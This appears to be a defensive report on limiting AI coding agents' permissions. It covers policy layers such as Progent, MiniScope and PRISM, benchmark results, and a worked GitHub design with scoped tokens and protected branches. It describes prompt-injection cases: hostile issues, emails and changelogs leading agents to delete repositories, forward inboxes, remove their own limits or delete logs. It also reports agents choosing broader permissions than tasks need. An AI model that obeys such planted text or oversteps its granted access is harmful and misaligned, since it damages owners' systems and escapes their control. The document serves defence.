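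ToolPrivBench and OverAct also use simulated tools, so they can test thousands of choices without damaging real systems or data, and give every model the same choices. But an agent working in a real repository has a longer history to consider and many more tools, often including a shell that can do almost anything. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models under equal conditions than for predicting how often an agent will overreach in real use.

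Even the comparisons soon go out of date, because companies replace their models every few months. A team that wants a current figure has to run the test again on the model it uses, with its own instructions and tools. FORTIS tested newer models than ToolPrivBench, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and according to Tu and Tu it still found substantial over-privilege.

### A careful agent with a broad token

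If the online shop switches to an agent that always chooses the narrowest sufficient tool, but leaves the agent's token able to change every repository, the shop can expect fewer accidents. But someone who steals the token can still change every repository, because the agent's choice of tools doesn't limit what the token allows.

Those habits also offer only partial protection against misdirection, because an agent that prefers the narrowest sufficient tool chooses it according to what it thinks the task is. If an attacker writes an issue that persuades the agent to delete a repository, the narrowest sufficient tool is one that can delete repositories.

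Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes around a trained model because training can't guarantee what it will do. Once the agent has shown that it can do its daily work with narrow tools, the shop can remove the broad permissions from its token. GitHub will then block anyone who steals the token from using them.

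## Systems that narrow permissions for each task

A token that covers all of an agent's tasks grants more permissions than any one task needs. Several research teams have therefore designed systems that narrow an agent's permissions for each task and enforce the limits in a program outside the model.

### A rule between the agent and its tools

A language model acts by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a repository and a branch. A policy layer checks each call against written rules before the call reaches the tool, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Ordinary code does this check, so hostile text can change which calls the model proposes but not how the layer checks them.

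Suppose the online shop's agent has to repair the date function in the repository "shop/checkout" and has its own branch for the work. One rule covers its pushes:

```
allow push
    when repository = "shop/checkout"
    and  branch = "agent/date-fix"
otherwise refuse, and tell the agent why
```

| Proposed push | Comparison with the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To "agent/date-fix" in "shop/checkout" | Both conditions match | Allowed |
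| To "main" in "shop/checkout" | The branch doesn't match | Refused |
| To "agent/date-fix" in "shop/pricing" | The repository doesn't match | Refused |

The agent's token may permit all three pushes, but the layer allows only one. The shop could change the last line of the rule so that the layer requests a maintainer's approval instead of refusing a push.

This rule doesn't check what the agent pushes, and a push may still start a workflow with other credentials. An agent with an unrestricted shell could also avoid the rule by running the push as a shell command instead of using the push tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that checks shell commands as well as the tools for reading and editing files.

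Many agents run without such a layer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several frameworks for building agents, which found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a push tool can then push wherever its token allows.

### Progent's explicit rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy layer with rules much like the one above. A rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the layer blocks any call that matches no rule. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

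Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to do a list of tasks that Alice emailed. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name.

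A separate program, called an SMT solver, checks each proposal by logic. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval. In the example, one email contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model proposes a rule that would allow this, the solver detects the addition, and an approver can reject it.

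Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

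In these tests, the researchers approved every proposed addition automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which alone reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each addition, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to any recipient, for example. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command, so the perfect result is probably a poor guide to how well ordinary users would do.

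GPT-4o is also an old model. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 6.8% of the attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is similar to the one with GPT-4o, but far fewer attacks succeeded against the newer model even without Progent.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires. For example, it could have prevented the GitLost leak only if the task didn't need the private repository.

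### MiniScope's smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions from the agent's plan instead of having a model write rules. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks up which of the service's OAuth scopes allow each one. It then weights each scope by the number of operations it allows and picks the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the plan.

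Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more permissions than it needs, because scopes overlap. Suppose a plan has to list issues and read a file. One scope allows listing issues and three other operations. Another allows reading files and three different operations. A broader scope allows both needed operations and three more. The two narrower scopes together give the agent eight operations, while the broader scope alone gives it five.

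MiniScope makes this choice by solving an integer program, in which x(s) is 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't:

minimise the sum of cost(s) · x(s), with every planned call covered by a selected scope

The user can refuse the resulting scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and checks every later call against what the user has granted.

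Counting operations is a crude way to compare scopes. Deleting a mailbox counts the same as reading a label unless a developer assigns them different weights. The count also ignores how much data a scope covers. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only events the user owns ranks as broader than the general scope for reading events, because it allows more operations. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is always a single set of scopes with the lowest total weight.

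Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with model-written requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added and how often it had to ask the user. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. This is good evidence for calculating the set instead of asking a model to guess it.

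None of these measurements shows how often attacks were stopped or tasks completed. Zhu and colleagues argue from the design that an agent can't make calls outside its granted scopes and that ordinary tasks run normally within those scopes.

Their own example shows why task completion needs measuring. A user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hostile instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent requests permission to send and delete mail. The user refuses, which protects the message but ends the task before the agent has replied. A user who wants the reply sent may approve both permissions.

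### PRISM's roles and blast radius

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for a plan, even if the plan includes unnecessary steps. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which tools the tasks themselves need. It runs sample tasks in a sandbox, removes some of the tools and checks whether the agent still succeeds. Trying every combination of 47 tools would take 2^47 runs, or about 141 trillion, so PRISM trains a model on a limited number of runs to predict the results of the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a fixed list of tools, and assigns a new task to a role based on the task's description.

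One agent with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. It used the command line in 31% of runs, but removing the command line made no measurable difference because the agent could read copies of the logs with a file tool. Someone relying on a usage log could therefore have wrongly concluded that the agent needed the command line. Removing the file tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

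Across 325 tasks, PRISM cut the average number of tools per role by 78.3%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% without limits, and the difference was not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also tested Progent, using rules they had written themselves:

| | All tools | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Tools available | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
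| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injection tests in which a high-risk action ran | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

To measure blast radius, the researchers map the connections between tools. They link two tools if the output of one can serve as input to the other, or if they saw a value pass between them in a test run. They then assume that an attacker controls one permitted tool, and count the high-risk tools the attacker could reach through the links. The blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools the attacker could reach from the permitted tool that suits the attacker best. If the attacker can reach three of 20 high-risk tools, it is 15%. With no limits, the attacker could reach them all.

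The measure counts tools without weighing the damage each can do, so a tool that can push to every repository counts the same as one that can push to a single branch. In two of the three task collections, tools that only read are not classed as high-risk. Still, fewer tools alone do not explain the result. When Luo and colleagues left out the step that considers the attacker's best starting point, the blast radius rose to 27.3%, while task completion barely changed.

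Progent's 20.5% in this table is compatible with the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported, because Luo and colleagues used their own rules and different models, and counted any high-risk action that ran during an attack. They also had an interest in their own system, PRISM, doing well. They tested it on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and acknowledged that the learned roles will fit less well as new kinds of task arrive.

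### Elastic least privilege

Progent, MiniScope and PRISM limit what an agent can do, but within those limits they give it no reason to prefer a narrow permission over a broad one. Agents often choose the broad one. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, how much privilege each action would require. They call the approach elastic least privilege because the agent's authority expands for a task and then returns to a small baseline.

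The owner sets this baseline and an outer envelope, beyond which the agent can't request anything. The organisation sets a ceiling of forbidden combinations, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Any permission above the baseline is a temporary lease, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time. Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the charge is:

cost per minute = power of the extra permissions ÷ (1 − share of a forbidden combination present)

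In the proposal's main example, an agent has to fix a build in a public repository. Reading code has a power of 1 and writing has a power of 3. The agent can already read strangers' issues, so one of the three forbidden properties is present. Permission to read the code therefore uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 units per minute. Writing would add a second property, so holding both permissions would use 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 12 units per minute.

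A planner that tries to use fewer units reads the code first and requests write access only when it is ready to make the change. It holds write access for six minutes and uses 93 units in total. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

In another example, a hostile issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling prevents it from publishing anything, even after it loses access to them, because their contents may still be in its context.

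Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a working agent. The numbers come from a short simulation with values chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against treating them as empirical results. They suggest an experiment comparing agents that see no costs, agents told to prefer least privilege, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget.

The planner might ignore the costs, or save its budget by leaving work unfinished. The ceiling and budget would still limit it, but only if all its credentials came through the system that issues the leases. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would bypass both limits.

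### Turning a loose request into a rule

A policy layer can enforce a rule exactly, but somebody has to decide what the rule should allow, and a request such as "Fix the failing build" doesn't specify that. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the same action can be right for one request and excessive for another. They study skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. In their example, a skill analyses a repository and sends its report to an outside service. Sending the report is fine if the user asked to share it, but not if the user wanted a local summary.

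Wu and colleagues changed such skills so that the extra actions ran only when a request called for them. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test.

A language model can also translate requests into rules, but hostile text may influence the translation. Suppose a stranger's issue claims that the build will work only if the agent changes the workflow files in every repository. If a model reads the issue and writes a rule allowing this, the policy layer will enforce a rule the attacker helped to write. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent's updates, and adds that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand.

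One approach is to set the limits before the agent reads anything hostile. Progent does this for its initial rules, and *Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope doing the same, setting the maximum permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. This works less well when the build log shows that the fault is in a file nobody expected. It also depends on a trustworthy request. When an agent responds to public issues, a stranger's text may be the request, so the repository's owner has to choose the limits in advance for each kind of job.

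If an agent finds during a task that it needs more permissions, Progent requires approval for each addition. This prevents a hostile file from silently expanding the agent's permissions, but someone may still approve a bad addition. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the approval prompt on facts from the trusted system, such as the assigned task and the permissions requested, rather than on the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have shaped.

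A fixed outer limit protects against bad translations as well as bad approvals. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for each role, a list of forbidden combinations, and a classifier that identifies the task. Progent also lets an organisation write permanent rules that no task-specific rule can override. If the shop permanently forbids pushes to the main branch, a manipulated model can't write a rule that allows them.

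The outer limit also has to account for what several agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Reviewing each permission separately could miss this. Parisel proposes a way to map such connections and illustrates it with an example, but doesn't test it on a real organisation.

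### What a fair test has to count

A system that refused every call would stop every attack, so a low attack rate is not enough to show that a system is useful. A fair test also has to report wrong refusals, delay, user effort and how well the system fits existing access controls. The three tested systems have reported only some of these:

| Cost | Progent | MiniScope | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Task completion about the same | No completion rate | Completion 1.2 points lower |
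| Delay | No figure, but extra model calls | 1–7% more running time | About 13 minutes to prepare the roles |
| User effort | 6% of rule updates need approval | Confirmation rate of 18–60% in simulated Gmail use | Confirmation in 6.8% of sessions |
| Fit with existing systems | Needs access to the agent's tool calls | Needs suitable OAuth scopes | Needs a realistic sandbox |

Measuring task completion misses some wrong refusals, because an agent may complete the task another way after the layer refuses a legitimate call. The user still gets the result but waits longer. A test should therefore also count how many refused calls were legitimate.

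The figures for user effort have different denominators, so they don't show which system interrupts people least. Progent's 6% applies to each update. If a long coding session has 30 updates, and each independently has a 6% chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.94^30, or about 84%. PRISM's 6.8% applies to a whole session.

Fitting a system to existing tools can also weaken it. Progent can run as a proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent may include the shell. Building Progent into the agent lets it check those tools too, but requires changing the agent's code.

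MiniScope can't grant anything narrower than the scopes a service offers. If it relied on GitHub's "repo" scope, a user who approved a read would also be approving writes. Elastic least privilege would need leases shorter than the one-hour lifetime of a GitHub App's token. To enforce a 20-minute lease, the shop would have to revoke the token early or put a proxy in front of GitHub.

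## A worked design for one agent and two hundred repositories

Suppose the online shop has grown into a company with 200 repositories, and an agent updates the outside libraries they use every week. The agent uses a language model because some updates also require changes to the shop's own code, for example when a library renames a function. The company and its numbers are invented. Most of the limits below are ordinary GitHub settings, and the rest require two small programs.

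### From 1,752,000 repository-hours to 10,400

At first the agent has one token that can write to every repository and never expires. A year has 8,760 hours, so the token provides this much write access:

200 repositories × 8,760 hours = 1,752,000 repository-hours a year

The company replaces it with a GitHub App that obtains a new token for each job. Each token covers one repository and expires after an hour:

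200 repositories × 52 weekly jobs × 1 hour = 10,400 repository-hours a year

This is about 168 times less. If a typical job takes ten minutes and the company revokes the token as soon as it finishes, the total falls to about 1,733.

The one-hour lifetime would achieve little if each token covered the whole organisation. There are 200 jobs a week but only 168 hours, so if the jobs were spread evenly, at least one valid token for all 200 repositories would exist at any moment.

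### What the measure leaves out

The largest omission is the App's private key, which creates the tokens. A thief with the key could request tokens for all 200 repositories at any hour, which restores the full 1,752,000 repository-hours a year. The company keeps the key in a key vault that only one small program can use. The program issues one token per repository per week and refuses other requests unless they come from a member of the platform team, which runs the company's shared tools. If the program fails, updates stop. A few days' delay rarely matters for routine updates, but somebody may have to install an urgent security fix by hand.

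Repository-hours also count an hour in an abandoned demo the same as an hour in the payment service. The count stops when the token expires, although a bad change made before then stays in the repository. The reduction from 1,752,000 to 10,400 mainly reflects what a thief could do with a stolen token, and it captures little of the risk that the agent is misdirected or makes a mistake. If a library's new version is malicious, the agent can propose it in all 200 repositories within a week, using a valid and narrow token each time.

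### The authority record

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The company starts by writing the agent's authority on one page:

| Entry | For this agent | What enforces it |
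|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer on the platform team, and a deputy | Nothing |
| Purpose | Propose weekly updates of outside libraries | Nothing |
| Repositories | The 200 on the installation list, one per token | GitHub and the token program |
| Allowed operations | Read code, write to side branches, open pull requests | GitHub, in part |
| Forbidden operations | Edit workflows, change the main version, approve changes, publish releases | GitHub, in part |
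| Expiry | One hour for each token, one year for the record | GitHub for tokens, the token program for the record |
| Who can trigger it | The weekly schedule and the platform team | The token program |
| Log | Every token issued, push and pull request | GitHub and the token program |
| Revocation | Suspend the App's installation, then delete the key | GitHub, once somebody acts |

GitHub will reject a push to a repository outside the installation, but it can't enforce the purpose stated in this entry. A token that can update a library on a side branch can also rewrite the checkout page there, so somebody has to check the change to know whether the agent kept to that purpose.

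Some prohibitions are only partly enforceable because GitHub's permissions are broader than the entries on the forbidden list. The permission to open pull requests also allows approving them, and the permission to write code also allows publishing releases. The company can close the second gap by restricting who may create version tags and by locking existing releases.

A small addition can make some promises enforceable. If the token program reads the record before issuing a token, it can refuse once the record is a year old. The owner then has to renew the record, and a forgotten agent stops working automatically. The program can't check whether the owner read the page before renewing the record.

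The entry on who can trigger the agent doesn't cover everyone who can influence it. The agent reads changelogs, so anyone who writes one for a library the company uses can put text in front of the model. The agent also reads private code and can change repositories, so Meta's Rule of Two calls for a reliable check on its changes. The entry should list both the people who can start the agent and the sources of the text it reads.

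Revocation should start with suspending the installation, which blocks both new tokens and those already issued. Deleting the private key only prevents new tokens, and existing ones can work for up to an hour. The record should name two people who can suspend the installation, and both should rehearse it, because the engineer who set up the App may be on holiday when the company needs to stop the agent.

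### Protected branches and code owners

GitHub accepts changes to a protected branch only under certain conditions. For the main branch of each repository, the company requires a pull request, passing tests and one approval. Administrators can exempt particular people or Apps from these rules, so they must not exempt the agent.

Code owners are people or teams responsible for particular files, which a file called CODEOWNERS lists. If the company turns on the corresponding rule, GitHub won't merge a change to those files until an owner has approved it. In a low-risk JavaScript project, the file could look like this:

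```
*                    @shop/developers
/package-lock.json
/.github/            @shop/platform
```

GitHub applies the last line that matches a file. The first line gives every file an owner. The second removes the owner from the lock file, which records the exact version of each library. The third assigns the platform team the workflow files and CODEOWNERS itself, which the company stores in the same folder. A pull request that changes only the lock file therefore needs approval from any account with write access, while one that changes any other file needs approval from a person who owns that file.

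Exempting "package.json" in the same way would be a mistake, because that file, which also lists the project's libraries, can contain commands that run during a build. Even the lock file needs some checking, since it records where to download each library as well as its version.

The agent must not be able to edit its own workflow, which defines its schedule, instructions and token requests. If it could, a hostile changelog could lead it to remove its limits and then make a harmful change. The company gives the App no permission to edit workflow files, and keeps the agent's workflow and the token program in a 201st repository where the App isn't installed.

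*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, raises the same concern with the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee isn't in the group entitled to ask. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and prohibiting them from changing their own privileges.

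Letting the agent approve its own changes would defeat the purpose of Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock, which requires two parties to agree. GitHub doesn't let users approve pull requests they opened, but the agent could add a commit to a colleague's pull request and then approve the pull request. The company can prevent this by requiring an approval from someone other than whoever pushed last.

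A second AI agent is a weak substitute for a second person. In Parisel's model, one agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, and a reviewing agent must read the update agent's pull request. A hostile instruction copied from a changelog could reach both. The reviewer may still catch ordinary errors, so its comments are useful, but the company shouldn't count its approval as independent.

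### What may merge without a person

Reading all 200 pull requests each week, at six minutes each, would take a person 20 hours. The company wants to merge some automatically, and it chooses them based on whether it could undo each change and how far the effects could spread before anyone noticed.

| Change | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update to a library used only in tests | Yes, by restoring the old version | One repository | Merge after a wait and passing tests |
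| Small update to an internal website | Usually | Employees | The same, in ten repositories first |
| Any update to the payment service | The code, but not payments or leaked data | Customers | A person approves |
| An update that alters stored data | Only with a recent backup | Every program that uses the data | A person approves and checks the backup |
| Any update to the public checkout plugin | Not on machines that have installed it | Other companies | A person approves |
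| A change to a workflow file | Not if it leaks a credential | Whatever the workflow can reach | The agent can't make it |

The first two rows apply only if the pull request changes nothing but the lock file. A version number alone is a poor guide, because the library's maintainers choose it, and an attacker who controls their account can label a malicious release a minor fix. Waiting three days gives other people time to discover such a release, and starting with ten repositories limits the first wave to 5% of the total. Neither measure helps much against malicious code that stays inactive for a month.

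A separate merge program applies these rules. It uses no language model and has its own App and key. The company installs that App only in the low-risk repositories, so GitHub will reject any attempt by the program to merge a change in the payment service. But the program can approve and merge changes in the low-risk repositories, so its key needs as much protection as the agent's.

Approval also comes too late to stop malicious library code from stealing the test job's token and secrets, because the tests run the new library before anyone decides whether to merge it. The agent's branch is in the company's own repository, so GitHub's restrictions on forks don't protect the token and secrets. The company therefore runs these tests with a read-only token and no secrets.

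Some projects already seem to sort agents' changes by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that sometimes merge pull requests without review. For pull requests written by agents, the share that skipped review was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For those written by humans, the share stayed between 8% and 14%. These projects may consider changes to tests harmless, but automatic merging depends on tests. If an agent weakens a test in an unreviewed change, a faulty library can pass that test a week later. In the company's design, a code owner must review every change to a test.

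### The people who read the rest

Suppose the merge program handles 120 pull requests a week and people have to read the other 80. At six minutes each, reading them takes eight hours. Reviewers under pressure can spend one minute on each and finish in 80 minutes, and GitHub records the same approvals.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

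By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. This increase, measured across the 564 developers with at least three active months, also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

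The benefit is probably real, but reviewers did not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. About half received a human approval with no comment, much as before.

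If these percentages and the growth in volume have the same starting point, there were 310 pull requests in the later period for every 100 in the earlier one. People reviewed about 211 of them, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. A steady merge rate shows that the extra work was not piling up unmerged, but it doesn't show that review remained effective, because the rate would have risen if reviewers had approved everything without reading it.

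The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is better evidence because it depends on what happens after merging. It fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden increase in obvious breakage. The researchers also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes after merging AI-written code, and found no clear excess over the new features opened in the same period. However, they acknowledge that these measures miss security incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. Nobody has a reason to revert a library that steals credentials but otherwise works normally, as the malicious version of Trivy did, until someone discovers the theft.

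He et al. excluded pull requests by bots such as Dependabot and Renovate, so their figures don't measure the work of an update agent. Bot updates may be easier to review because they resemble each other, but reviewers may read the fiftieth one less carefully than the first.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence, with some complications, from the repositories of 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. For a group with stronger signs of automation, called fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. But that group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before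 coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the queue either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate 21.5% lower than the comparison group. The AI reviewer may have caught real problems or merely added comments that someone had to answer, and we can't tell which from the merge rate.

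He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer read. The company can also limit the agent's updates to the number its reviewers can handle. If 80 updates are waiting for human review, the token program stops issuing tokens until the number falls. Some libraries will then stay out of date for longer, including some with known weaknesses, so security fixes should be reviewed first.

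### What the official guidance requires

The guidance from the cyber agencies and from NIST, the US standards institute, does not legally bind the company. A regulator or a customer's contract might require similar controls, and the company can make the record compulsory for its own staff.

The agencies' joint guidance is the more complete of the two. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it on 30 April, and in late July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still urging organisations to review it. Its recommendations cover most of the authority record but leave the difficult decisions to the organisation:

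| Subject | What the agencies recommend | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk | Which person or team that is |
| Identity | Give each agent its own keys, list it in a registry and refuse any agent not listed | Whether 200 weekly jobs are one agent or many |
| Operations | Grant the minimum scope for approved tasks | Which operations the task needs |
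| Expiry | Set an expiry on delegated authority and record who granted it | How long it should last |
| Approval | Require a person's approval for high-stakes actions | Which updates are high-stakes |
| Revocation | Plan and test how to contain a compromised agent | Who may stop it, and how quickly |

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The original token violated this advice. Whether the new design complies depends on the repository. The agent can't change the payment service's main version, but it can still read the code and propose changes, so a cautious company might leave that repository out of the installation.

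They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work. Most library updates only change a version number, which Dependabot or Renovate can do without a language model. The company could use one of these bots for routine updates and start the agent only when an update breaks the tests. If that happened in one job in ten, the agent's write access would fall from 10,400 to 1,040 repository-hours a year. The bot would still need its own credential, but instructions in a changelog couldn't redirect it.

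For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies accept approval by several agents. This is a weaker check if the agents run on the same model or read the same hostile text. The merge program's fixed rules are a better second check for routine updates, since they don't depend on a model's judgement.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) outlined a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for responses by 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they follow and how they limit prompt injection. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". In mid-November, its *Software and SI Agent Identity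 and Authorization* still described a "potential" project, and the centre had published a summary of the comments but no finished guide.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post drawing on those comments, gives more practical advice. It warns against sharing credentials with agents, long-lived tokens and broad scopes, and the company's first arrangement had all three. It also warns of approval fatigue, a risk to weigh against the agencies' calls for human approval. Requiring a person to approve all 200 updates would appear to follow the joint guidance more closely than requiring approval for 80, but the reviews might be less careful.

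NIST also recommends tokens that work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. GitHub's App tokens lack this protection. Until GitHub offers an alternative, the company can limit its tokens' permissions and lifetimes, but it can't stop a thief from using one before it expires.
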